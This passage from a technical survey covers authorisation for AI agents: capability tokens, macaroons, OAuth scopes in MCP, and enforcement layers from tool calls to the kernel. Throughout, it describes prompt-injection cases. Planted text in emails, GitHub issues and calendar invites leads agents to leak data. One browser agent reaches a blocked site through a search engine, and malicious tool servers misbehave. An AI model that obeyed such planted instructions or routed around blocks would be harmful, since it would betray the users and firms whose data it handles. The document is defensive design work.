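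The object-capability model applies the idea to whole programs. *Vouchsafe* (2026) summarises the version in Mark Miller's *Robust Composition*, in which a program's authority comes from the references it possesses, and designers limit what programs can do to each other by controlling how references spread. An object can get a reference in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it has the reference when the system starts. The firm sets up the assistant with access to the shared mailbox.
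- **Parenthood:** it creates the other object. The assistant creates a draft and can therefore edit it.
- **Endowment:** its creator supplies the reference. The assistant starts a translation agent and gives it the draft.
- **Introduction:** an object with references to two others passes one of them to the other. The program that handles incoming mail passes the assistant a reference to the record of the customer who wrote.

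An agent cannot get a capability by guessing or by reading a name in an email. If the records tool accepts only capabilities, and the assistant has them only for the customers in today's complaints, the number 5120 in a stranger's message gives it no access to a record. A reviewer can also use the capability model to work out the most that each part of a system could ever reach. If nothing that can communicate with the translation agent has access to the salary records, the agent cannot get that access either.

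This protection weakens when one token covers many resources. The draft *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, describes a token that lets its holder query several resources. The holder then has to name the resource separately in each request, which brings back the confused deputy problem. The report proposes that the holder first derive a token for the single resource and put that one in the request. For Dana's assistant, ordinary code should derive the token, using the sender's address to find the record. If the model did this, the stranger's email could influence which record it chose.

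### Attenuation with a macaroon

Attenuation means adding limits to a right when passing it on, and never removing any. The best-known token format for this is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a text. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the right value for a given text, and knowing both the text and the value does not reveal the key.

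The service that owns the resource has a secret root key *K*. It makes a macaroon from an identifier *id* and then adds restrictions, or "caveats", *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Each step uses the result of the step before it as the key:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

The finished token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last value, *s*<sub>n</sub>, which serves as its signature.

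Suppose the firm has decided to let the assistant send replies, and the mail server has issued it a macaroon for this. A complaint arrives in Portuguese, and the assistant wants a translation agent to send the finished reply to customer 4411. It derives a narrower token:

| Step | Added by | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mail server | identifier m-204 | *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, "m-204") |
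| 1 | mail server | operation = send | *s*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>0</sub>, "operation = send") |
| 2 | assistant | recipient = customer 4411 | *s*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>1</sub>, "recipient = customer 4411") |
| 3 | assistant | draft = 802 | *s*<sub>3</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, "draft = 802") |
| 4 | assistant | single use, number 5531 | *s*<sub>4</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>3</sub>, "single use, number 5531") |
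| 5 | assistant | time before 15:10 | *s*<sub>5</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>4</sub>, "time before 15:10") |

The translation agent gets the six texts and *s*<sub>5</sub>. When it makes its request, the mail server uses the identifier to look up *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*<sub>5</sub>. It then checks every caveat against the request.

The agent can add a limit, such as an earlier deadline, by using *s*<sub>5</sub> as the key for the next step. To remove the 15:10 deadline, it would need *s*<sub>4</sub>, which isn't in the token and can't be calculated from *s*<sub>5</sub>. To change the customer number, it would need *s*<sub>1</sub>. It could add a caveat for customer 5120, but that would make the token useless, because every caveat must hold and no message can go only to customer 4411 and also only to customer 5120. The assistant still has the wider token with *s*<sub>1</sub>,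 so the added limits bind the translation agent but not the assistant.

Cryptography alone can't enforce the single-use caveat, because the agent can copy the token and every copy has a valid signature. The mail server therefore has to record the first use of number 5531 and refuse any later use. If the firm runs two mail servers that don't share this record, the agent could send the reply twice.

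The assistant can derive the token without contacting the mail server. Birgisson and colleagues compare this with two older approaches, in which an intermediary either forwards each request itself or asks the target service to issue a new credential. Both take extra time and infrastructure.

A macaroon can also include what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. In their example, someone emails a link to a private photo, and the link works only for people who can prove they belong to a group on an unrelated site. Roles cannot express the rule that the assistant may send a reply only after Dana has read it, but the firm could enforce that rule with a third-party caveat. The token would require a fresh proof from the program Dana uses to review drafts, and that program would issue one for draft 802 only after she had opened it.

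The main drawback is that only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon. A second service that had to check the same token would need *K* and could then make tokens of its own. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that this makes every verifier a potential forger. A newer format called Biscuit avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over earlier public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption.

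### Tokens built for agents

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, released in March 2026, uses Biscuit to delegate rights along chains of agents. The person or system that starts a task signs the first block, which lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent, a narrower set of rights and a reason, which must not be blank. In Prakash's example, the coordinating agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browsing tools and 50 cents, and the research agent gives a temporary agent the search tool and 10 cents. A final block can record the result and the cost, but these are the executing agent's own report unless someone else also signs the block.

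The protocol adds little time or data. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In a live test with two calls to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds.

The security test is less informative than its 100% rejection rate over 600 attempts suggests. The attempts were six attacks repeated 100 times each, including an altered token, an expired token and a request for a tool outside the permitted set. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. It missed a delegation beyond the maximum depth and a delegation with a blank reason, because ordinary tokens have no rules against either. All six attacks targeted the tokens rather than trying to mislead a model. The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, so an agent with 50 cents could give two others 50 cents each and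 the token check would accept both. The surrounding software therefore has to keep the running total.

Other systems put different limits in the token. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that issues a new one for each tool call. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. If an agent delegates a token with action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the new token must satisfy

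*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

The depth must fall at every step, so a chain cannot continue forever. But the action and the resource stay the same. Apart from an optional limit on behaviour, an agent can't narrow a token from a whole mailbox to a single customer, which the assistant did with the macaroon.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens as one part of a larger defence. At the start of a session, the system issues a signed token for each tool the agent may use, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. It also sorts tools into five levels of risk, from reading to destructive operations, and blocks the riskier levels when it detects an attack. Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, with and without attacks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode and a simple agent loop, attacks succeeded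 49.2% of the time without protection, 38.7% with only a safety policy in the model's instructions, and 26.4% with SafeHarness.

Those results are for four layers of defence together, including input filters and a second model that reviews tool calls, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the tokens alone. Each token also covers a whole tool. A token for sending mail would limit the number of messages, but the model would still choose the recipients. The name would therefore be separate from the right, which caused the problem at Tymshare.

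CAPMAS, which Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher introduced in September 2026, addresses the earlier step of deciding which rights to put in the token. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects rights by comparing their meaning with the task, then issues them as macaroons. For the Portuguese complaint, it might select the rights to read one draft and create a translation. A model may make this selection, and it can choose the wrong rights. The macaroon prevents later agents from adding rights but doesn't ensure that the original selection was correct.

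### OAuth scopes in MCP

Most tokens that agents use today follow OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to access a service without giving the application their password. An OAuth token has one or more scopes, short labels such as `files:read`. The 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth for servers that agents reach over the web, but makes authorisation optional.

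In Dana's office, the process would begin when the host's MCP client contacts the mail server without a token. The server replies with a 401 error and the scope it requires, say `mail:draft`. The client finds the responsible authorisation server and opens it in Dana's browser, where she approves the request. The client then receives a token and includes it in every call. If the mail server doesn't specify a scope, the client requests all the scopes in the server's published list. That list should contain only what basic use requires, but it may include more.

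The client must state which MCP server a token is for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. If Dana's client sends a token to the wiki server, that server can't use it to access her mail.

When the assistant first tries to send a reply, its token lacks the necessary scope. The process for requesting more has four steps:

1. The mail server responds with error 403, the code `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope, `mail:send`.
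2. The client combines this with the scopes it requested earlier, which gives `mail:draft` and `mail:send`.
3. It returns to the authorisation server with the combined list and asks for a new token.
4. It repeats the original call, and after a few failures it treats the refusal as permanent.

The specification recommends that clients acting for a user attempt this instead of giving up. An email with planted instructions could therefore trigger the attempt, and the client might ask Dana to grant `mail:send` because a stranger wanted the assistant to send something.

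Combining the scopes keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs, but it also lets permissions accumulate. Nothing removes `mail:send` after the assistant has sent its one reply, and the next request for a new scope will include it again. With a macaroon, by contrast, the assistant could add a single-use limit before passing the token on.

The scope `mail:send` also doesn't specify a customer. If the firm's policy allows replies only to customer 4411 and the system translates that policy into this scope alone, the limit is lost unless the mail server checks it separately. MCP lets a server use a call's arguments to decide which scopes it needs, so a server could define a scope for each customer, though few firms are likely to want thousands of scopes.

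Prakash adds that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it, since only an authorisation server can issue one with fewer scopes. OAuth tokens do differ from macaroons in this way. Prakash also claims that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original authorisation. This is harder to accept, because *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same exchange standard, RFC 8693, as producing a token that records the delegation chain.

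### What a valid token cannot prevent

Hardy's compiler wrote to the billing file because a user told it to, and requiring the user to supply a capability for the output file solves that problem. An agent is different because text it reads can change what it tries to do, so it can misuse a right that it properly holds. *DelegateGuard* (2026) argues that designers should therefore treat any agent that has read a message or a tool's output as adversarial by default.

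The translation agent could use the same valid token to send customer 4411 a version of draft 802 that contains only an apology, or one that also contains the addresses of twenty other customers. A check that examines only the operation, the recipient and the token must either allow both messages or refuse both. To tell them apart, the system needs to examine the content or track where it came from.

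Suresh and Gao take the second approach for certain arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Whoever writes the policy marks some sources as trusted, including the user's instructions, and the system rejects a value for one of these arguments if the value appears only in untrusted text. In Dana's office, it would refuse to send a reply to an address that appears only in the body of an email, but would allow the address in the customer's record. This would also inconvenience an honest customer who has just changed address.

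Suresh and Gao tested *AGENTCAP* on AgentDojo's 949 attacks and on 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on either, and the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of that of unprotected agents. The results are strong, but each comes from a single run, and Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for the benchmark's tools. They acknowledge that their system can't make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source. Checking the recipient also does little to control the text of a reply, which has to draw on the customer's email to be useful.

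Tokens can also be stolen. Macaroons and MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, although a macaroon's caveats can restrict where it works. According to *Authorization for AI Agents*, an article on a personal website, an employee at the software company Vercel gave an AI agent called Context.ai an OAuth token for their whole Google Workspace account. Three months later, in April 2026, an attacker used the token, stolen from Context.ai's systems, to enter the account without the employee's password. A token limited to one calendar, or to one afternoon, would have been much less useful to the attacker.

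Tying a token to a cryptographic key reduces this risk, because a thief then needs both. But the key must be kept where the model can't reveal it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can be trusted to keep a secret if the prompt is clever enough. Users add to the risk of a leak when they paste an OAuth token into an agent's prompt, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation describes as increasingly common. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that keep credentials with an intermediary. The model proposes a call, and the intermediary checks the call before adding the token, so the model has no token to leak.

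Sources also differ on whether to restrict delegation. The Agent Identity Protocol allows three delegations by default, and *AGENTCAP* has a similar limit. Bucci and colleagues consider such limits harmful. An agent that may not delegate can share its secret key or carry out requests on another agent's behalf, and in both cases the record no longer shows who was responsible. Murray and Grove, in *Non-Delegatable Authorities in Capability Systems*, present a way to grant a right that the recipient can't pass on in the same form. That would deal with a copied token, but it wouldn't stop the recipient from acting for someone else. A depth limit is still useful against agents that delegate by mistake or endlessly start sub-agents, as long as nobody relies on it to contain a hijacked agent.

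### Roles and capabilities compared

| | Roles | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **What the server checks** | who is making the request and which roles that principal has | whether the token is genuine and the request meets its limits |
| **Typical extent of a right** | everything a job requires | as little as one operation on one resource |
| **Giving a sub-agent access** | an administrator assigns it a role | the holder adds limits and passes on a token |
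| **Confused deputy** | possible, because the request names the resource and the role supplies the right | avoided if each token names a single resource |
| **Theft** | the thief must log in as the principal | a stolen bearer token works within its limits until it expires or someone cancels it |
| **Finding out who has access** | an administrator reads the list of assignments | difficult if holders can pass tokens on privately |
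| **Keeping two duties apart** | a rule forbids one principal from having both roles | the issuer must track who holds which tokens |
| **Ending access** | remove the assignment | let the token expire, or keep a list of cancelled ones |

Capabilities suit agents because an assistant may start a sub-agent that exists for only a few seconds, too short a time for an administrator to assign it a role. Bucci and colleagues argue more broadly that every system based on identity, roles or attributes supports sharing poorly, particularly between organisations that don't trust each other.

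Roles are better than tokens when an organisation needs an overview. With roles, Dana's manager can look up everyone who may send mail in the firm's name. If the assistant instead derives macaroons by itself, the mail server has no record of the translation agent until that agent's token arrives. Checking one token also isn't enough for the manager to enforce the rule that no agent may both draft and send, since an agent could collect the two rights from different sources. Signed chains such as Prakash's show how each token reached its holder, but only once someone presents the token.

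The firm could use roles to decide which tokens the assistant may receive, and short-lived tokens for the work itself. Hardy was sceptical of such mixtures because, in his experience, systems that added capabilities to traditional access control sometimes suffered more from the disadvantages of both than they gained from the advantages. He concluded that capabilities must be the foundation.

His warning applies to Dana's office. Suppose the assistant has a token for one reply to customer 4411 but is also logged in to the mail server under an account that may write to anyone. A planted instruction could then get the assistant to send a message through that account, bypassing the token's limits. For the mixture to work, the mail server has to refuse any message from the assistant that comes without a token.

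## Through which interfaces: where an agent's actions are checked

A role or a token limits the assistant only where some software checks it. A reply to a customer may pass through the program Dana has open, the mail tool, the operating system it runs on, and the mail server. Any of these could block the reply, but each has different information about the request, so a rule that is easy to enforce in one place may be impossible to enforce in another.

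### Five levels of restriction

A firm can limit an interface without removing it. In Dana's office, the limits might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools shown | the host lists the drafting tool but not the sending tool |
| Calls allowed | the mail server refuses every call to the sending tool |
| Arguments | the drafting tool accepts only customers who wrote in today |
| Data returned | the records tool leaves out payment details |
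| Access for sub-agents | the translation agent gets the text of one draft and no tools |

Tool definitions often put few limits on arguments. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a `send_message` function that doesn't restrict who may receive the message. They recommend that an email tool distinguish internal addresses from external ones, and approved recipients from those the model inferred. These checks don't cover what the message contains.

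Limits on returned data matter because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, and the model can copy it into the next draft. If Dana asks how many parcels were late this week, the assistant needs only a number, but a general database query could return every affected customer's full record. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a database tool treat totals, ordinary reads and access to sensitive columns as separate operations.

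The review recommends narrowing a sub-agent's access at each handover. It also recommends that the receiving agent check its own policy before it accepts the task and again before it calls a tool. Existing products may not narrow access at all. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, the review found that one agent calls another using its role's permissions, and nothing narrows these to what the user delegated.

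### Hiding a tool and forbidding an action

Hiding a tool from a model only makes the model unlikely to call it, so the server must still refuse forbidden calls. Even a refusal may not prevent the action if the agent can perform it another way.

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied, for example, an attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The user asked the agent to investigate a problem reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone could post. An attacker had written instructions into the report, telling the agent to copy the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker. Meng and colleagues tried to stop another agent, browser-use, from navigating to Hacker News, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

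The same could happen in Dana's office. If the assistant can use a browser, it can open the firm's webmail page and click "Send", even though the host never showed it a sending tool. The click doesn't call that tool, so the tool's enforcement point can't block the email. To forbid sending, the firm needs a check that every route to sending passes through, as complete mediation requires.

### Permissions on resources: AC4A

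Attaching a permission to a resource instead of a tool is one way to cover several routes to that resource. Progent, an access-control system for agents, can restrict an email tool to certain recipients, but the rule applies only to that tool. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which one permission applies to every mapped tool and web page that reaches the resource.

Suppose the firm connects the assistant to Dana's calendar so it can offer customers a time for a call. The calendar application describes its contents as a tree, with years at the top, then months, then days. `Year(2026)::Month(June)` means every event in June 2026, and `Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29)` means only the events on June 29. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January. Permission for a branch includes everything below it.

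The application also defines a set of actions. For a calendar, these might be *read*, *write* (change or delete an event) and *create*. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as (`Year(2026)::Month(June)`, read). The actions don't overlap, so permission to write doesn't include permission to read.

When the assistant calls the calendar, AC4A intercepts the call and checks it in four steps:

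1. The application's permission function takes the name of the operation and its actual arguments, and returns the permissions that the call needs.
2. For each needed action, AC4A collects the resources that Dana has granted for the same action.
3. It subtracts the granted resources from the needed ones, using a second function that the application supplies.
4. It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

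For one action, let *N* be the set of needed resources and *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h*<sub>k</sub> the granted ones. The subtraction is

*R*<sub>0</sub> = *N*

*R*<sub>i</sub> = the union of difference(*n*, *h*<sub>i</sub>) over all *n* in *R*<sub>i−1</sub>,

and the call needs *R*<sub>k</sub> = ∅.

Suppose Dana has granted only (`Year(2026)::Month(June)`, read), and the permission function lists individual days:

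| Request | Needed | Left after subtraction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 15–16 June 2026 | read 15 and 16 June | nothing | allow |
| Read 30 June–2 July 2026 | read 30 June, 1 July and 2 July | read 1 and 2 July | refuse |
| Add a call on 29 June 2026 | create on 29 June | create on 29 June | refuse |

In the second request, subtracting June removes 30 June but leaves 1 and 2 July. AC4A refuses the whole call, even though the assistant has permission to read 30 June. It shows Dana the two missing days, and if she adds permission to read them, the assistant can retry successfully.

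The permission function may also round up to whole months, so the second request would need permission for both June and July. This is safe, but Dana would have to grant access to all of July to let the assistant see two days of it.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. With read permission for June 2026, their agent could check that month's availability but could not see July or add an event on 29 June. The same permissions worked for an agent that called the applications directly and for one that used a browser.

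### What AC4A relies on applications to report

AC4A does not check what a calendar operation actually does. If the permission function returns only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A checks January and lets the call through. The paper's sample calendar function seems to have this flaw because it identifies the resource only by the start of the requested period. A request for 30 June to 2 July would appear to need only June, but the assistant would also get two days of July.

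The subtraction function has to be correct too. It can safely leave too much but never too little. If it can't compare "the last five card payments" with "the payments in January", for example, it can return the whole need, and AC4A will refuse the call. Sharma and Grossman consider the check sound as long as the function never returns resources outside the original need. This condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it and allow every call. The result must also include everything that the grant does not cover:

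Need \ Have ⊆ Remaining ⊆ Need.

Some leaks remain even if both functions are correct. For example, an agent that is allowed to read only this week's events can learn something about next week from an event marked "weekly".

On web pages, a configuration file takes the place of the permission function. It links parts of the page to resources and actions, and AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts that the agent doesn't have permission for. People outside the company that runs a site can write these files, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. But a redesign of the page can break the file, and any part of the page that the file doesn't mention stays visible. The boxes also don't check the request that a button sends, so an agent might be able to trigger a covered button with a keyboard shortcut.

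The paper's two case studies show that the check works when the mappings are right. Sharma and Grossman report no measurements of delay or of how often the mappings are wrong. They regard writing and maintaining the mappings as the system's main practical limitation.

### The same request at different enforcement points

AC4A needs a description of each application because it works close to the agent's tools. Other systems check actions at a later point, and Surapani and colleagues give an example of how this can change the decision. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary to an outside address. The assistant then tries to send the email.

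A check next to the model can read the tool's name and the recipient's address, but it can't connect the address to the invitation unless other software tracks where the address came from. A sub-agent that calls the email tool directly bypasses this check. A wrapper around the email tool can require internal recipients but can't distinguish this message from one the user requested. The mail gateway receives a valid token and an outside address, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through.

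The software that runs the whole agent can track the invitation's influence and refuse a call because of it, but only the mail service can stop a call that bypasses that software. Surapani and colleagues conclude that checks near the model have more information about the task and checks near the resource are harder to bypass, so they recommend several layers of checks.

### Browser requests: ceLLMate

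A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, which are hard to write policies for. A rule that allowed clicks at position (246, 1023) would cover a different button on every page. Meng and colleagues instead check the HTTP requests that the clicks cause the browser to send. A request to place an order is the same kind of request however the agent reached the button.

The browser extension ceLLMate depends on an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each security-relevant request a name, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder. Ideally, the website's developers would publish this list. A policy then allows each named action, forbids it or sets a condition on it. One example policy lets an agent buy from Amazon only if the total is at most $50. The order request doesn't include the total, so the extension copies it from the checkout page and compares it with the limit when the request goes out.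 If the page hasn't yet updated the total, the extension compares the wrong number, so ceLLMate slows the agent's actions to make this less likely.

For webmail, a sitemap could give the request behind the "Send" button its own name. The firm could then let the assistant read and draft in the browser while blocking that request.

Meng and colleagues tested the system on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They mapped 51 of its operations by hand and gave the agent permission to read and write issues. To simulate an agent that an attacker fully controlled, they wrote scripts for 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. The extension blocked all 12, which confirms that the blocking works, but every attack needed an action that the policy forbade. An attacker who put stolen data into a permitted comment would have succeeded, because ceLLMate does not examine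 the contents of comments.

Choosing the policy was less reliable than enforcing it. Three language models picked the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. For shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a maximum price, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. The user can correct these choices before ceLLMate applies them. The extension doesn't cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. An action missing from the sitemap also gets no added protection.

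### The tool server's process: AgentBound

Checks on tool calls and browser requests rely on the tool doing what its name suggests. But an MCP server is ordinary software that often runs on the user's computer with all the user's rights. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that offers map searches but secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The model's call looks harmless because the damage happens inside the server.

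AgentBound puts each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and the network. Each server comes with a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses within these limits, and the container blocks everything else. In Dana's office, the wiki server could connect only to the wiki, so a compromised version couldn't read her other files or send them elsewhere.

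The second step provides much of the protection. Among manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated for 296 popular servers, 83.1% included outgoing network access and 74.1% included permission to read files. A server with both could steal data if the user didn't restrict which folders it can read and which addresses it can contact.

A language model generated these manifests from the servers' code. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy as judged by developers, but 74% of the 96 projects contacted did not respond, and the percentages correspond to only 17 accepted manifests and 4 rejected ones. The comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is more informative. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries and matched completely for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the errors were missing entries, which would block something a server needed to do rather than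 give it too much access.

In security tests, AgentBound blocked nine attacks that tried to reach files, programs or addresses outside the permitted set, but it missed attacks that stayed within the limits. In one of these, the description of a server that told the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another server's tool. Neither server needed forbidden access. Similarly, a container around the firm's mail tool would have to allow contact with the mail server, so it would let through replies that leak information as well as legitimate ones.

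### The operating system

When an agent runs a script, a check on tool calls may show only that the script ran, even if a command inside it does something the policy forbids. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and use the network. A sub-agent's programs inherit all the rules of the agent that started it, and the sub-agent can add rules but can't remove any.

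The ActPlane evaluation used 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before saving a finished change. For each rule, a language model produced two recordings of permitted work and three of violations. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three methods that check prompts or tool calls. All four methods performed similarly when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool, but the other three missed almost all violations in which the forbidden step was hidden in a harmless-looking file.

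Many of ActPlane's errors came from translating English rules into precise ones. Rules that were too narrow missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 cases where ActPlane wrongly blocked permitted work. Letting the model revise the rules once raised detection to 94.7%, but the model had seen the missed violations, so detection would probably be lower on new ones.

The wording of a refusal also affected whether the agent complied. The agent complied after 31.4% of detections when it got a bare error message, and after 97.7% when ActPlane explained which rule applied and what to do instead.

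The kernel has little information about meaning. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instructions that 64 software projects give their agents. A check like ActPlane's can enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Another 38% depend on what a file contains, which the check doesn't inspect. Such a check could stop the assistant from opening the payroll folder but not from mentioning payment details in a reply.

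*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends kernel checks as a backstop for fixed prohibitions, with other software to check whether an action fits the user's intention. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a way to connect the two. One component produces a list of permitted operations based on the agent's identity, the sources of its inputs and the tool's declared needs. The kernel then restricts the tool's process to that list.

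| Enforcement point | Can check | Can miss | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call (Sharma and Grossman) | operation, arguments and the resources they refer to | what the tool does internally; wrong mappings | none |
| Browser request (Meng and colleagues) | named actions on a website | content of permitted actions; WebSockets | 7.25–15% more time for 11 page actions |
| Tool server's process (Bühler and colleagues) | folders, addresses and other system access | misuse within those limits | under 1 ms per operation; about 90–430 ms at start-up |
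| Operating system (Zheng and colleagues) | files, programs and connections, including those used by scripts | file contents and purpose | 1.9% on recorded agent work; up to 8.4% on a heavy computing job |

These delays are short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to choose its next step. The larger burden is likely to be describing tools, websites and rules accurately.

### How limits get lost between layers

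Several enforcement points also need several versions of the same policy, each in terms that the software there can use. Zhou and Zhang show how a limit can disappear in the process. A user allows an assistant to send one summary, *S*, to Alice:

| Stage | What it records or checks |
|---|---|
| User's approval | send *S* to Alice |
| Written policy | operation: send; content: *S*; recipient: Alice |
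| Credential | send mail |
| Mail service | the credential is genuine and allows sending mail |

The assistant can now send anything to anyone, even though the policy is correct, the credential is genuine and the mail service checks it properly. The OAuth scope `mail:send` has the same weakness. Surapani and colleagues observe that the usual permission labels describe what an API can do instead of what a task requires.

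Zhou and Zhang express the requirement for avoiding this as a condition. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is everything that this implementation allows to happen, ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy allows, and α translates real events into the policy's terms. The condition is

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

In the example, the implementation allows the mail service to deliver *S* to Bob. In the policy's terms, this is (send, *S*, Bob), but the policy contains only (send, *S*, Alice), so the condition fails. It fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob, because the condition covers everything the implementation allows, so a log with no violations can't show that the implementation preserves the policy's limits.

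The system can repair the loss by adding the content and recipient to the credential and having the mail service check both. It can also check them before the request reaches the service, as long as no request can bypass the check. The implementation may block more than the policy does, though this prevents some useful work. The condition doesn't ensure that the policy expresses what the user wanted.

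The condition also covers authority that a list of permissions would miss. If Dana's assistant can send mail through the "ready" folder, the implementation allows something the policy doesn't.

Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and tool descriptions use a sufficiently restricted formal language, there are no unchecked routes, and the translation α never leaves out a resource that a call might reach. The sample calendar function in AC4A seems to break the last requirement, since it would report only June for a request that also reads July.

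### Effect contracts

To supply the descriptions that such a check needs, Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts. An effect contract states which resources a tool operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. For saving a draft in Dana's office, it might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Saving a draft |
|---|---|
| Resources accessed | the drafts folders |
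| Data sent | none, unless the folder is "ready"; then the whole draft |
| Recipients | the customer, at five o'clock |
| Changes | adds one draft |

An enforcement point could compare this description with the policy before each call. It would let the assistant save an ordinary draft but not save one to "ready". AC4A's permission functions and ceLLMate's sitemaps already provide part of such a description by connecting a call or request to an action, but they don't record where the data goes afterwards.

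A contract will block permitted work if it lists effects the tool can't have, and will let violations through if it omits an effect the tool does have. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining analysis of the tool's code, records of its past behaviour and its developers' descriptions. For outside services whose code the firm can't inspect, they suggest trial runs in an isolated environment and monitoring of outgoing data. Such a trial could still miss delayed effects, such as mail that the drafting tool sends after the firm has stopped watching. Contracts also need updating when a tool's behaviour changes.

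Zhou and Zhang present effect contracts as a research direction and haven't tested them. If the firm uses an outside mail provider, it would still depend largely on that provider to disclose what happens to a draft after the assistant saves it.

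## Under what conditions: context, limits and history

With an effect contract, the mail server can determine that a call will send draft 802 to customer 4411. Whether it should allow the call may also depend on the time, where the draft's text came from, whether Dana has read it, and how many replies the assistant has already sent that day. These are conditions, the last of the five inputs to an access decision. To check them, the server needs information that isn't in a list of permissions.

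### Rules about attributes

The general method for writing such conditions is attribute-based access control (ABAC). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it for NIST, the US standards institute. An ABAC system decides each request by checking attributes of the requester, attributes of the resource and environment conditions against a policy. An attribute is a named value, such as "department = support". Environment conditions are facts that don't depend on the requester or the resource, such as the time or the current threat level.

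Access-control lists and roles are roughly special cases of attribute-based access control, in which the system checks only the requester's name or role. Using other attributes avoids rapid growth in the number of roles, which Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". For example, a hospital might let staff open medical records only if they have recently been trained in data protection. This needs only one rule, and the decision changes when someone's training record changes.

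Suppose the firm lets the assistant send replies, but only if all of the following hold:

- **Time:** it is between 9:00 and 17:00 on a working day.
- **Recipient:** the reply goes only to the address in the record of the customer who complained.
- **Sensitivity:** the draft has the label "ordinary", which excludes payment details and information about other customers.

| Request | Time | Recipient | Sensitivity | Decision |
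|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology to customer 4411 at 10:30 | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| The same apology at 19:00 | no | yes | yes | deny |
| The same apology at 10:30, with a copy to the customer's brother | yes | no | yes | deny |
| Reply at 10:30 that includes card details | yes | yes | no | deny |

The server can read the time from its own clock and look up the customer's address, but it has no independent source for the draft's sensitivity and can't rely on a label the assistant chose.

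### What the checker has to know

Conditions differ in how much the enforcement point has to know:

| Condition on | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The current request | the recipient is the customer who complained | the request, a clock and the customer records |
| The origin of the data | the draft contains nothing from the payment records | labels that stay with data as programs copy and combine it |
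| Past actions | Dana has opened this draft | a record of earlier events |
| A shared total | all agents together send at most 50 replies a day | one count that covers every agent |

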